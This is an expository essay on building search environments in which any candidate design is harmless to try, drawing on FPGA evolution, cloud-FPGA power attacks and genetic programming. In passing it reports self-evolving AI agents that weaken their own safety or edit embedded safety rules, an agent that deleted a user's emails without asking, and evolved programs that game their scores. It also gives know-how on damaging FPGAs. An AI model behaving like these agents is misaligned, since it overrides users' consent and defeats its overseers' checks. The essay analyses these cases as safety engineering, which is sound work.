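# Designing search substrates where any candidate is harmless to try

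## What it means for every candidate to be harmless

Some design problems are too complex to solve on paper, so engineers solve them by trial. A procedure proposes a design, runs it, measures the result, and then proposes another. Evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning, and newer systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program all work this way. They need a place to run designs that nobody has examined, some of which will be bad in ways nobody foresaw. A harmless search substrate is a place built so that even these designs do no lasting damage.

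Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues describe an everyday case in *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*. They used Google's Vizier software to search for a good chocolate chip cookie. Vizier suggested amounts of sugar, salt, vanilla and other ingredients, within ranges the team had drawn from recipes on the internet. Bakers made the cookies, volunteers tasted and rated them, and Vizier used the ratings to suggest the next recipe, for 144 rounds. When the project moved to the cafeteria at Google's headquarters, where one recipe meant about 1,000 cookies, the food service insisted on the right to veto or edit recipes before anyone baked them.

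Vizier was the *optimizer*, a process that proposes candidates, receives scores and proposes again. Each recipe was a *candidate*, one thing the optimizer tries. The kitchen and dining room were the *substrate*, the physical or software environment in which candidates run, and the tasters' ratings supplied the *score*. A bad candidate produced a batch of unpleasant cookies. The same loop can drive a robot's motors or execute code on a networked computer, where a single candidate may destroy the robot or the data.

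### The formal condition

Let $R$ be the set of recoverable states, meaning the states from which the operators can restore everything they need to protect. Let $C$ be the set of candidates that the optimizer can express. Write $T(s,c)$ for the states that can result from trying candidate $c$ in state $s$. This is a set because the same candidate may turn out differently on different occasions. The substrate is harmless if

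$$T(s,c) \subseteq R \quad \text{for every } s \in R \text{ and every } c \in C.$$

Any sequence of trials then stays in $R$, by induction. The search starts in a recoverable state $s_0$. Suppose the state $s_n$ after $n$ trials is also recoverable. Whatever candidate comes next, the new state $s_{n+1}$ lies in $T(s_n, c_{n+1})$, and by the condition that whole set is inside $R$. The argument doesn't depend on how the optimizer chooses candidates, so the guarantee holds whether it chooses them randomly or strategically.

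The proof is short because it depends mostly on the definition of "state". The step from one trial to the next works only if $s$ includes everything that affects what later candidates can do. Wear is the plainest example. *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020) describes evolution on a physical four-legged robot with adjustable legs, and notes that longer experiments bring gradual wear and a higher chance of sudden damage. A gait that is safe for a new joint may snap an old one. If the state omits wear, a designer can find every gait harmless on a new robot and still have one break a leg late in the run.

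The state also includes leaked information and anything one candidate leaves behind for the next. If a candidate sends a password to an outside computer, wiping the machine does not make the password secret again. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines language-model agents that store highly rated episodes in long-term memory and retrieve them later to guide new decisions, which can cause their behaviour to drift toward the unsafe. Such an agent may look fine in each trial even as its memory changes.

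The set $R$ also depends on a judgement about what needs protecting. The *harm model* is the designer's list of what counts as damage and how a candidate could cause it, and "harmless" is defined only relative to that model. In the cookie experiment, the chefs' veto guarded against unpleasant recipes but didn't protect visitors with egg allergies. Egg was a fixed ingredient in the initial recipes, so every candidate was harmful under a harm model that included allergies. A harm model can also list the right damage but omit a way of causing it, and then a candidate can cause that damage despite a proof that it is harmless.

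### Why a low average risk is not enough

If a designer requires only that damage be rare, a long search can still be likely to destroy the equipment. If one candidate in 100,000 does so ($p = 10^{-5}$), the chance of surviving $N$ independent trials is $(1-p)^N$, or roughly $e^{-pN}$. For 250,000 trials, that is $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%.

Searches of that length are not unusual. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson ran 5,000 generations of 50 candidates on a real chip, which he could do because no configuration could damage it. For a 99% chance of finishing such a run, the risk per trial would have to be about one in 25 million. Establishing that figure by testing is impractical, because 95% confidence would take some 75 million trials without a failure, 300 times the length of the search itself. The designer instead needs an argument based on how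 the substrate works, and that argument may as well aim for zero risk.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) applies the repeated-trial argument to reinforcement learners (programs that learn by acting and collecting rewards) that are guaranteed to eventually perform as well as possible in any computable environment. Such a learner has to keep trying everything, because an action that has always given low rewards might give high rewards forever after one more attempt. If a course of action destroys the learner with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, and the opportunity keeps returning, then the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. So with probability 1 the learner either gets destroyed or loses the ability to reach its own destruction, which Cohen,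 Catt and Hutter count as incapacitation. The theorem assumes that the environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever.

Much of reinforcement learning avoids this result by assuming an ergodic environment, where the learner can get from any state to any other. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) identifies a related assumption in the wider theory of sequential decisions, that the expected loss from any single action is bounded. A harmless substrate must be built so that an assumption of this kind holds, except that the operators, not the learner, must be able to return the system to an earlier state. In *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark that varies how reversible a control task is, every method that relied on the learner's own caution or recovery skills ended up in the irreversible trap as reversibility fell, while learners that received resets kept learning. Past a certain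 point, the trapped learners lacked the force to climb out.

The 8% figure also assumes that trials are independent, which they aren't under selection. Thompson's algorithm gave the fittest candidate twice as many expected offspring as the median one. If candidates with a harmful trait leave twice as many offspring as the rest, the odds of meeting the trait double each generation, and the trait spreads from one candidate in 100,000 to half the population in about 17 generations. Harmful traits do go with high scores in practice. In *Evolving Gaits for Physical Robots with the HyperNEAT Generative Encoding*, Lee, Yosinski and colleagues (2013) bred walking patterns for a four-legged robot and rewarded distance travelled. The evolved gaits repeatedly required more torque than the motors could safely give.

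Selection can also remove harmful candidates. A candidate that crashes its program usually scores nothing and leaves no descendants. But whether selection removes or favours harmful candidates depends on the score, and a candidate that wrecks the equipment does so before selection can remove it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that rewrites its own Python code and keeps a growing archive of variants. Over 80 iterations, it went from solving 20% to 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software. They found no harmful behaviour, but warn that the loop could amplify misalignment from generation to generation if the benchmark leaves out safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports harmful drift in self-evolving agents, including weakened safety training and insecure tools the agents made themselves, even when the underlying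 model was among the best available.

### Search whose products nobody can list

The stronger condition is most attractive for open-ended search, which keeps producing new kinds of things instead of closing in on a stated goal. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) described the safety problem early on in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They saw a basic tension between creativity and control, because the products of such a search lie so far from its starting conditions that predicting them may be intractable. Under the name "selective discovery", they ask how to find desirable points in a search space without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. As a simple benchmark, they suggest finding as many novel behaviours as possible without once trying a behaviour that crashes into a wall. A harmless substrate leaves the search unchanged and instead makes the crash harmless.

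Later work explains why steering the search is so hard. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines an open-ended system as one whose products are both novel and learnable to an observer. Novelty here means that, for an observer whose knowledge stops at time $t$, there will always be later products that are harder to predict than earlier ones. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any list of dangerous products drawn up at $t$ becomes outdated, so a system that passes inspection on today's products may exceed the acceptable risk with tomorrow's.

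The formal condition does not require a list of candidates. It applies to every candidate that can be expressed, and the designer fixes what can be expressed before the search begins. Nobody can list all the Python programs that a self-rewriting agent might produce. It is much easier to list the files, devices and network connections that a program can reach from inside a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code), and a proof about those also covers programs that nobody imagined.

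This works only as long as the boundary stays where the designer put it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, for its model of self-modifying programs, that a program can edit any safety rule written inside it, so an unconditional rule has to be stored where the program cannot write. Sheth and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after it compressed its working memory and lost the instruction, stored there, to ask first. If the mailbox had kept deleted messages for a month, the user could have recovered them.

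*Hyperagents* (2026), on a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, is more pessimistic and warns that sandboxing and controlled evaluation may become strained or infeasible as self-improving systems grow more capable. That is a forecast, but it identifies the right weakness, because the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the designer's account of $T$. The condition also covers only trying a candidate, not using it afterwards. Sheth and colleagues mention scientific discoveries that enable dangerous biological agents. A simulation could make such a discovery without causing harm, and the harm would begin when somebody read the result.

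### Where a designer can intervene, and at what price

A designer has five places to act on the path from proposal to consequence.

1. *Limit what the optimizer can express.* Lee and colleagues restricted the range of each joint so that the robot's parts could not collide. Programming languages have a counterpart in closure, the property that any combination of the allowed parts runs without failing.
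2. *Reject a candidate before it runs.* The cafeteria chefs did this. So does *Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent whose fixed core refuses any edit that alters a protected file by a single byte.
3. *Override the candidate while it runs.* The robot's motors switched themselves off when current, temperature or torque rose too high. In control theory, the aim of an override is to keep the system inside a safe set, the states from which some sequence of actions avoids damage forever.
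4. *Restore the substrate afterwards.* Thompson reset his chip before each trial, and the operators of *Infinity Machine* can roll back every generation.
5. *Run the candidate against a copy.* Lee and colleagues evolved their gaits in a physics simulator and moved only the best gait from each of 20 runs to the real robot.

Most serious systems combine several of these approaches. The choice determines which component has to be correct: the encoding, the checker, the monitor, the backup or the simulator.

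One of protection's two drawbacks is that it can exclude good solutions. Lee and colleagues blocked high-torque combinations of joint positions on the real robot, but left this rule out of the simulator because it narrowed the kinds of gait that evolution could explore early on. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable for a checker. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, when programs and their evaluation are unbounded, no checking procedure that always finishes can accept every improvement and refuse all other changes.

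*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) shows that, for systems that modify themselves many times, how many good changes a checker must reject depends on whether it estimates safety or proves it. A statistical classifier makes mistakes, and keeping its error rate low enough for a long run makes it reject nearly all good changes. In the paper's worked example, with a million proposed changes and a total allowance of one expected mistake, the best possible classifier accepts about 87 good changes. A gate that accepts only what it can prove safe lets through about 500,000, if it can prove half of them. That assumption is generous, since on GPT-2, a small language model, such a gate passed 35% of the safe changes, and its zero-risk guarantee depended on estimated constants. Losing two thirds of the good candidates is still far better than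 losing almost all of them, so zero risk is the better choice over a long search whenever a proof is available.

The other drawback is that a simulator is not fully realistic. Lee and colleagues' best gaits averaged 25.4 centimetres per second in the simulator, but the fastest gait on the real robot reached 14.5. Most transferred badly, largely because the real motors were too weak and shut down. Yet the simulator allowed 40,000 trials per run, compared with 180 in earlier work on the hardware, and 14.5 centimetres per second was still the fastest that anyone had made that robot walk.

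## Reconfigurable chips that no configuration can short-circuit

The way his chip's internal wires connected let Thompson run 250,000 circuits that nobody had examined. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which becomes a different circuit whenever somebody loads a new configuration, a string of bits called the bitstream. An optimizer can easily mutate and recombine bitstreams, but on many FPGAs some of them describe circuits that overheat the chip.

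### How a string of bits becomes a circuit

Thompson's *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* describes a typical FPGA as an array of hundreds of logic blocks with wires to connect them. Electronic switches control both, and memory cells on the chip hold the switch settings. Some settings determine what each block computes, and others determine which wires it connects to. Setting a block to any of the 16 logical functions of two inputs takes four bits, one for each combination of inputs.

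The danger lies in the wiring. A block outputs a 1 by connecting its output to the supply voltage through a transistor, and a 0 by connecting it to ground. If two blocks drive the same wire, one to 1 and the other to 0, current flows from the supply through both transistors to ground with very little resistance. The transistors heat up and stay hot as long as the configuration remains loaded.

Whether a bitstream can create such a conflict depends on the type of switch. Many FPGAs have used pass gates, transistors that each connect one block's output to a shared wire when a bit is on. If eight outputs can reach a wire this way, only nine of the $2^8 = 256$ settings of their bits rule out a conflict. One of these connects nothing, and the other eight each connect a single output. Random bits leave one such wire safe about 3.5% of the time, and all ten of ten such wires safe about three times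 in $10^{15}$.

A multiplexer does the same job with three bits. It treats them as a number from 0 to 7 and connects the input with that number to the output. All eight settings are safe because none of them connects two inputs, so a search over these bits needs no filter.

The Xilinx XC6216, Thompson's chip, used multiplexers throughout. It had 4,096 cells in a 64 by 64 grid, each connected by one-way links to its neighbours to the north, east, south and west. A multiplexer on each of a cell's four outputs selected either the result of the cell's own logic or the signal arriving from one of the other three sides, so each wire had exactly one driver whatever the configuration. Thompson concluded that no configuration of the cells could damage the device, and he let the algorithm write to the real chip without legality checks.

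This guarantee covers the cells but not the pins at the chip's edge, which connect to other components. If a configuration turns an input pin into an output, the pin can conflict with whatever drives it from outside. Thompson chose one input pin and one output pin before the experiment and kept both out of the search.

### Thompson's search

The circuit had to tell two tones apart. It received a square wave of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz and had to hold its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell passed a signal on in a few nanoseconds, about five orders of magnitude faster than the waves the circuit had to time, and many people thought it couldn't work.

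The evolutionary algorithm could configure a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's cells. Each cell took 18 bits to describe, so a candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, and there were $2^{1800}$ possible candidates, a number with 542 digits. The first generation was 50 random strings. After that, the algorithm copied the best candidate unchanged into each new generation and bred the other 49 by recombining parents and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.

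A trial began with a pulse on the chip's reset line, to clear anything that earlier candidates had left behind. A desktop computer then wrote the 1,800 bits, and a tone generator played ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage during each tone. If $i_t$ is the reading for tone $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones, the score was

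$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|.$$

The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ differ by less than 1%. Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. Without this correction, the search got stuck on such circuits. Because of the absolute value, either tone could be the "high" one, and the best circuits switched from one convention to the other during the search.

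Each trial took five seconds, so the 250,000 trials took about 14.5 days, most of the two to three weeks that the experiment lasted. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. By generation 2,800, the only remaining defect was rapid glitching on one of the tones, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson continued the search to generation 5,000 and saw no further change.

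At intermediate stages, the output took on shapes that Thompson says "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". Evolution was using the transistors as analogue parts rather than for ordinary logic, in ways that designers carefully avoid. The safety argument still held because it depended only on how many outputs drove each wire, not on signals being clean zeros and ones.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced the wires back from the output and found that only about half of the hundred cells had any path to it. Next he searched for the largest set of cells he could hold at a constant 0 or 1 without changing the circuit's behaviour, which left 32 he couldn't hold fixed. Some of those had no connected path to the output. Holding one such cell's logic constant badly degraded the circuit, even though none of its neighbours used that logic's result as an input.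 Thompson suggested that these cells affected the circuit through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling with adjacent components.

So although no configuration would damage this chip, a cell can still affect cells it is not wired to. This matters when two candidates share a chip, or when a candidate shares one with the circuit that scores it. In *Checking for Electrical Level Security Threats in Bitstreams for Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, Gnad, Rapp and colleagues describe the same weakness in FPGAs that several users share. One circuit can disturb another, or pick up information from it, through the common power supply, even with no logical connection between them. They recovered a secret encryption key this way on a small Lattice chip. If leaked information counts as harm, checking how the circuits are wired is therefore not enough to rule harm out.

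### What happens when wires can have two drivers

In *FPGA Viruses* (1999), Hadzic, Udani and Smith showed that a bad configuration can destroy a chip whose blocks share wires through pass gates. They loaded configurations with deliberate conflicts into an Altera chip and measured the supply current with the clock off. A single conflict drew more than the 10 milliamperes that the data sheet allowed, and the current rose almost in proportion to the number of conflicts. In several trials the conflicts destroyed the chip, which no longer accepted any configuration.

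They also calculated how many conflicts it takes to push the chip past its rated temperature. The transistors may reach 135 °C. In a room at 25 °C, that leaves a margin of 110 degrees. The chip's package warms by 35 degrees for each watt it has to shed, so

$$P_{\max} = \frac{135-25}{35} \approx 3.14\ \text{W}, \qquad I_{\max} = \frac{3.143\ \text{W}}{5\ \text{V}} \approx 629\ \text{mA}.$$

In their measurements, each conflict drew roughly 12.6 milliamperes, so more than about 50 conflicts exceeded this rating. Exceeding it makes a chip more likely to fail but doesn't guarantee failure.

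Hadzic and colleagues were thinking of an attacker, but an optimizer could create as many conflicts by accident. If each block outputs 1 as often as 0, random configuration bits put the wire with eight pass gates in conflict with probability $1 - 2(3/4)^8 + (1/2)^8$, or about 80%. In a random first generation, a candidate with little more than 60 such wires would have about 50 conflicts.

The paper proposes three defences, each of which acts at a different point on the way from bitstream to damage.

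| Defence | Cost | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the configuration file before loading it | Extra time on every load; needs the file format, which manufacturers were reluctant to publish | Conflicts inside the chip and, if the checker knows the circuit board, at its pins | Damage that doesn't come from a conflict |
| Sense the supply current and cut the power | Extra protection circuitry | Conflicts that exist as soon as the configuration is in place | A short pulse of current; conflicts that start later, when the running clock makes the normal current hard to tell apart |
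| Build the chip without pass gates | Fewer blocks per chip and lower clock rates | Every conflict inside the chip | Conflicts at the pins |

Hadzic and colleagues considered removing pass gates uneconomic for general use. A long search changes that calculation because the alternative, checking each design, has to be repeated for every trial. The checker that Gnad and colleagues built, which looks for circuits that could disturb or spy on others, needed about two minutes for one design. At that rate, checking Thompson's 250,000 candidates would have taken about 347 days. The checker would also have rejected some of the most interesting candidates, because it limits the number of feedback loops that run without a clock, and Thompson's final circuit had many. A chip without pass gates is slower and less dense, but it adds no checking time to each trial and excludes no circuit that it can physically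 form.

Multiplexers alone don't rule out short circuits, though. *Inducing Non-uniform FPGA Aging Using Configuration-based Short Circuits* (Cook, Arscott and colleagues, 2022) describes work on the Artix-7, a modern Xilinx chip that routes its signals through multiplexers. Legal designs activate only one input of each multiplexer, but the bitstream can activate two. The manufacturer's software normally refuses to produce such a bitstream, but an optimizer that writes the bits directly bypasses that check. A designer therefore has to check whether every pattern of control bits selects exactly one input.

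Their experiment also shows that short circuits can do lasting harm without destroying anything. They ran configurations full of short circuits for 36 days, let the chip rest for 26, and then ran them for another 92. The chip's sensor read almost 178 °C, against a rated maximum of 100 °C. By the end, the worst-affected part of the chip was 8.5% slower, and none of the loss had come back during the rest. Yet every connection they tested still carried both a 0 and a 1. (Cook and colleagues write that the 1999 study did not show actual damage, but it does report destroyed chips.)

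An 8.5% loss is close to the safety margin in the manufacturer's timing figures, which other researchers had put at about 10% for an older Xilinx family. Past that margin, designs that should work may start to fail. A single five-second trial would cause no measurable loss, so a trial-by-trial test for damage would pass every candidate. But after 15 days under these conditions, roughly the total trial time of Thompson's search, the chip had lost 3.7%.

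The experiment needed a power supply that could deliver about 8 amperes, which suggests that a supply too weak to do harm would be a cheap protection. The 1999 list omits it. If the Altera chip's supply could never deliver more than 629 milliamperes at 5 volts, then by the calculation above the chip as a whole could not exceed its rated temperature in a room at 25 °C. This limit works without delay because it doesn't have to detect anything.

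### Evolvable hardware after the XC6200

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 family soon after Thompson's experiments. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, explain why this hurt the field so much. The XC6200 was safe to configure at random, and its bitstream format was public, so researchers knew what each bit did. Manufacturers then moved to undocumented and strongly encrypted formats for reasons of cost and security, so researchers often couldn't tell which configurations of the newer chips were dangerous.

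Virtex, the family that replaced the XC6200, could be short-circuited by a bad bitstream, so researchers had to add the safety themselves. *Safe Intrinsic Evolution of Virtex Devices* (Hollingworth, Smith and Tyrrell, 2000) was an early paper on this problem. One solution is to fix the routing in advance, in a form known to be safe, and evolve only the contents of the lookup tables. A lookup table is a small memory that stores a block's output for every combination of inputs. With four inputs it holds 16 bits, and each of the 65,536 possible settings is a valid logical function that leaves the wiring unchanged. The drawback is that evolution can no longer change how the blocks are connected.

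Beckhoff, Koch and Torresen (2010) found in *Short-Circuits on FPGAs caused by Partial Runtime Reconfiguration* that swapping parts of a circuit while the rest keeps running can also cause short circuits, even with the manufacturer's ordinary tools and an untouched bitstream. Some were brief spikes, and others lasted as long as the circuit ran. Beckhoff and colleagues wrote a scanner that detects such cases and can run inside a working system. For a search, $T(s,c)$ therefore has to include loading a candidate as well as running it.

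A more thorough approach is to build a second, safer FPGA on top of the first. In a virtual reconfigurable circuit, an engineer designs an array of simple blocks and multiplexers as an ordinary circuit, and the manufacturer's software compiles it into a legal bitstream. That bitstream never changes. The optimizer writes only to the ordinary memory that holds the virtual array's settings. Gwaltney, at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, designed a core of this kind for control systems and evolved a signal filter on it. An engineer can also fix the whole circuit and let the optimizer change only a few numbers. In *Real Time Evolvable Hardware for Optimal Reconfiguration of Cusp-Like Pulse Shapers* (2024), a genetic algorithm adjusts four parameters of a pulse-shaping circuit, 40 bits in all.

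This works on any commercial FPGA, including those with secret formats. But the virtual layer takes up space, slows signals and uses more power, and the manufacturer's compiler joins the trusted base, the set of things that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The search space also shrinks, from Thompson's $2^{1800}$ candidates to $2^{40}$ for the pulse shaper. The tradeoff is worthwhile for somebody who wants a well-tuned filter, but not for somebody who hopes, like Thompson, that evolution will find uses for the physics that designers ignore.

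Thoma and Sanchez (2004), in *A Reconfigurable Chip for Evolvable Hardware*, returned to the hardware solution. Their POEtic chip was to use multiplexers for all connections between cells, and they accepted the extra space and delay to rule out short circuits. Each cell sends signals out through eight multiplexers, and three bits select one of eight sources for each. No combination of the cell's 76 configuration bits can produce a short circuit, so an optimizer could in principle control all of them. To keep the search manageable, Thoma and Sanchez suggested evolving 22 bits per cell and fixing the rest.

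A POEtic cell can be set to rewrite part of its neighbours' configuration while the circuit runs, so a candidate can turn into a circuit that the optimizer never proposed. This would bypass a safety check that only examined bitstreams before loading, but it can't cause a short circuit on POEtic because the rewritten bits also form a legal pattern. When Thoma and Sanchez published the design, however, only a 12-cell test chip was in production, so they had no experiments to report.

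The revival came from outside the field. Project IceStorm (2015), an open-source effort, worked out and documented the bitstream format of the iCE40, a cheap low-power FPGA from Lattice. Whitley and colleagues used it to evolve circuits directly on a chip again. One iCE40 logic block has 864 configuration bits and they used 96 blocks, so an unrestricted candidate would have had almost 83,000 bits. They cut this down with three restrictions:

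- a block could receive signals only from its eight nearest neighbours, and all longer wires were off limits;
- it could take signals from at most two of those neighbours at a time;
- it could perform only a single logical function.

Evolution with populations of 50 produced one circuit whose output swung widely and another that pulsed at roughly a target frequency, each in about 100 generations.

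They justify the restrictions as a way to shrink the search, and don't claim that the iCE40 is safe under arbitrary bits. The restrictions may well rule out conflicts, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Even 5,000 trials without a failure can't, because a longer search could still run into a rare one. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) went further and evolved Thompson's tone discriminator again, by mapping the structure of the XC6200 onto the iCE40. Copying the older chip's structure might also preserve its safety, provided that the mapping gives every wire a single driver. The new set-up loads over 130 times more configurations per second than previous approaches, so a remote chance of damage per trial matters more.

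Recent searches for better FPGA designs tend not to test candidates on a chip. *FINNAS* (2026) evolves small neural networks for sorting particle-physics data on an FPGA. It scores each candidate using a short training run and a software estimate of the hardware it would need, with a penalty that grows as the design exceeds the size limit. *VPR-Evolve* (2026) has a team of AI agents rewrite the program that arranges circuits on an FPGA, and judges each version by running it on a target design. Neither search can burn out a chip while it runs, but the candidates in *VPR-Evolve* are ordinary software, so the risk is to the computer that runs them.

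### Damage without a short circuit

A circuit in which every wire has one driver still uses power, because its transistors draw current each time they switch. If enough of them switch fast enough, they can overload the chip or the equipment around it. Thompson didn't need to treat this risk separately in his harm model, but it has become the main concern on large modern FPGAs.

Cloud companies rent such chips to strangers, who can design their own circuits. *Denial-of-Service on FPGA-based Cloud Infrastructures* (La, Pham and colleagues, 2021) describes four protections at Amazon's cloud service. Amazon inspects the customer's design, generates the bitstream itself, blocks direct access to the port that configures the chip, and monitors the chip while it runs. These measures keep out short circuits, but La and colleagues got past them with designs that had no short circuit and drew too much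 power. A design that required 369 watts crashed its machine immediately. Crashed machines were unavailable for about one hour to more than 200 hours.

The machines did come back, so their state was, strictly speaking, recoverable, but in the worst cases recovery took more than eight days. The paper warns that nearby equipment may also be harmed, since neighbouring machines can share a power supply or cooling. The designer therefore has to consider the state of the whole rack, not just the chip.

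La and colleagues also explain why monitoring can't be the first line of defence. Power demand can climb from a few watts to, in theory, over a kilowatt within a few nanoseconds. The current sensors that Hadzic and colleagues had in mind respond in a few microseconds, about a thousand times too slowly. La and colleagues therefore want every design scanned before it runs, with monitoring as a backup once the scan has ensured that the chip will stay within known limits. They rebuilt an existing scanner to handle the large chips in data centres.

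A limit on total power doesn't solve the problem either. *How to render cloud FPGAs useless* (2025), a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress security conference, describes a test of whether a hot spot could ruin a cloud FPGA that stayed within its normal power budget, with the cooling on. The researchers concentrated the power in less than 1% of the chip's logic and wiring, and after a few days some wires were up to 70% slower. That would usually make the chip too slow for realistic designs, and a cloud company couldn't rent it out again without risking errors in the next customer's work.

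The researchers tried several variants but did not manage to burn out the chip or cause permanent errors. Part of the reason is that multiplexers are inefficient. Only one path through each multiplexer is active, so most of its transistors sit idle. The memory cells that hold the configuration, about a billion of them on a typical data-centre chip, also sit idle. This idle silicon made multiplexers look uneconomic in 1999, but it now gives some protection against heat by keeping the hot parts apart.

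On a modern chip, keeping a search in one small area does not prevent local overheating, and a selection rule that rewards speed or activity might push candidates towards it. Thompson's search also stayed in one corner of its chip. That corner was 2.4% of the XC6216, a larger share than the hot spot occupied on the chip in the 2025 work. But the two chips are decades apart, and there is no sign that Thompson's search slowed his chip.

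The CCC talk recommends scanning designs before they run, restricting access to certain resources such as the networks that distribute clock signals, monitoring the chip while it runs, and checking its health. Only the restriction on resources resembles the XC6216's guarantee, because it removes dangerous candidates from the set a user can express. Scanning depends on a good description of what overheats a chip, and monitoring has to detect local heating that barely affects the total power.

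A health check finds damage after it has happened, but it can stop slow damage from building up over thousands of trials. In their later experiments, Cook and colleagues measured speed at 420 places on the chip, which took about three minutes after a 40-minute wait for the chip to cool. Each measurement covered a chain of 80 elements. If these contribute equally to the delay, a single element that became 70% slower would change the total by less than 1%. A check for the kind of damage reported in 2025 therefore has to time individual wires, as the researchers did.

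Whether a worn-out chip counts as irreversible damage depends on what the operators need to protect. A laboratory with spares can replace the chip, but the circuit that evolved on it may be harder to replace. When Thompson moved his final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, and evolution took another 100 generations to restore perfect performance. Whitley and colleagues loaded their evolved pulse circuit onto three other chips of the same model. It produced no output on two and ran at a completely different frequency on the third.

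## Languages in which every program can be run safely

On Thompson's chip, every string of bits described a circuit that the cells could run without damage. A programming language can have a similar property if its designer makes sure that every possible program in it runs without failing. Researchers in genetic programming needed such languages because they put programs together at random.

Genetic programming breeds computer programs. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes its usual form, in which each program is a tree. The leaves hold inputs and constants, such as $x$ and 3, and the other nodes hold functions, such as addition. The search works much like Thompson's, starting from a random first generation, but it breeds trees instead of strings of bits. Crossover replaces a branch of one parent with a copy of a branch from another, and mutation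 replaces a branch with a new random one.

### Closure

Since a branch can end up almost anywhere in a tree, every function has to handle any value the other functions return. This requirement is called closure, and Poli and colleagues divide it into two properties. *Type consistency* means that all functions take and return the same type of value, such as a number. *Evaluation safety* means that no function fails while the program runs.

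Designers can often get type consistency by changing a function slightly. An ordinary "if" needs a true-or-false value as its first input, but an addition returns a number. A version that takes four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, avoids this problem by returning $c$ if $a < b$ and $d$ otherwise.

For evaluation safety, the usual method is to replace risky functions with protected ones. Protected division, often written %, works like this:

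$$a \,\%\, b = \begin{cases} a/b & \text{if } b \neq 0 \\ 1 & \text{if } b = 0 \end{cases}$$

So $x \,\%\, x$ is 1 for every $x$, including 0. This gives the search an easy way to make the constant 1, just as $x - x$ gives it 0.

The patch also makes some odd programs possible. For example, $(x-x)\,\%\,(x-5)$ is 0 for every $x$ except 5, where the division fails and the patch returns 1. A program can add a multiple of this expression to correct its answer for the training example at $x = 5$ and leave its other answers unchanged. This raises its score without making it better at the problem. Dick (2017), in *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming*, notes that genetic programming often exploits the quirks of protected functions in ways that fit the training data and fail on new data. Such a program is harmless to try, but it may give wrong answers to somebody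 who later relies on it.

Physical actions can have the same protection. Poli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose "move ahead" instruction does nothing if the move is illegal or might damage the robot. This instruction is a simple shield, a component that blocks dangerous actions. A random program can call it at the edge of a precipice without sending the robot over. But detecting a precipice is harder than checking whether a divisor is zero, so the guarantee depends on the robot's sensors and on the designer having thought of precipices.

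### Types, penalties and ranges

Typed genetic programming lets a language mix several types of value and makes crossover and mutation respect them. For example, if mutation removes a branch that returned true or false, the new branch must also return true or false. This prevents type mismatches without forcing every value to be a number. But 0 usually has the same type as other numbers, so ordinary types don't prevent division by zero, and a typed language still needs protected functions.

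Another option is to catch the error when a program fails and give that program a low score. Poli and colleagues warn that if most programs fail, they all get nearly the same low score, and selection has little basis for choosing between them. Some errors also go unreported. In many languages, for example, a whole number that grows too large silently wraps around. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 search for software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The search found solutions that made the braking force so large that the simulator's number overflowed to zero, and a force of zero earned a perfect score.

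A penalty also comes too late for a robot that has already gone over the edge.

Dick tested interval arithmetic as a way to find failures before running a program. It starts from the range of each input and works out the range of values that each branch could return. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, dividing by $x$ is unsafe because the range includes 0, but dividing by $x + 0.5$ is safe because its range is 0.5 to 1.5. The method also rejects some safe divisions. It treats the two $x$'s in $x - x$ as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1, so it would reject a division by $x - x + 0.5$, which is always 0.5.

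Dick first gave every program that failed this check the lowest possible score. Over 250 generations, the share of invalid programs did not fall substantially, because crossover and mutation kept making new ones. A branch that is safe on its own may be unsafe under a division. Dick then changed crossover and mutation to repair such cases by replacing the function above the new branch with one that could accept the branch's range. On most of the eight test problems, this search improved faster than the one with penalties.

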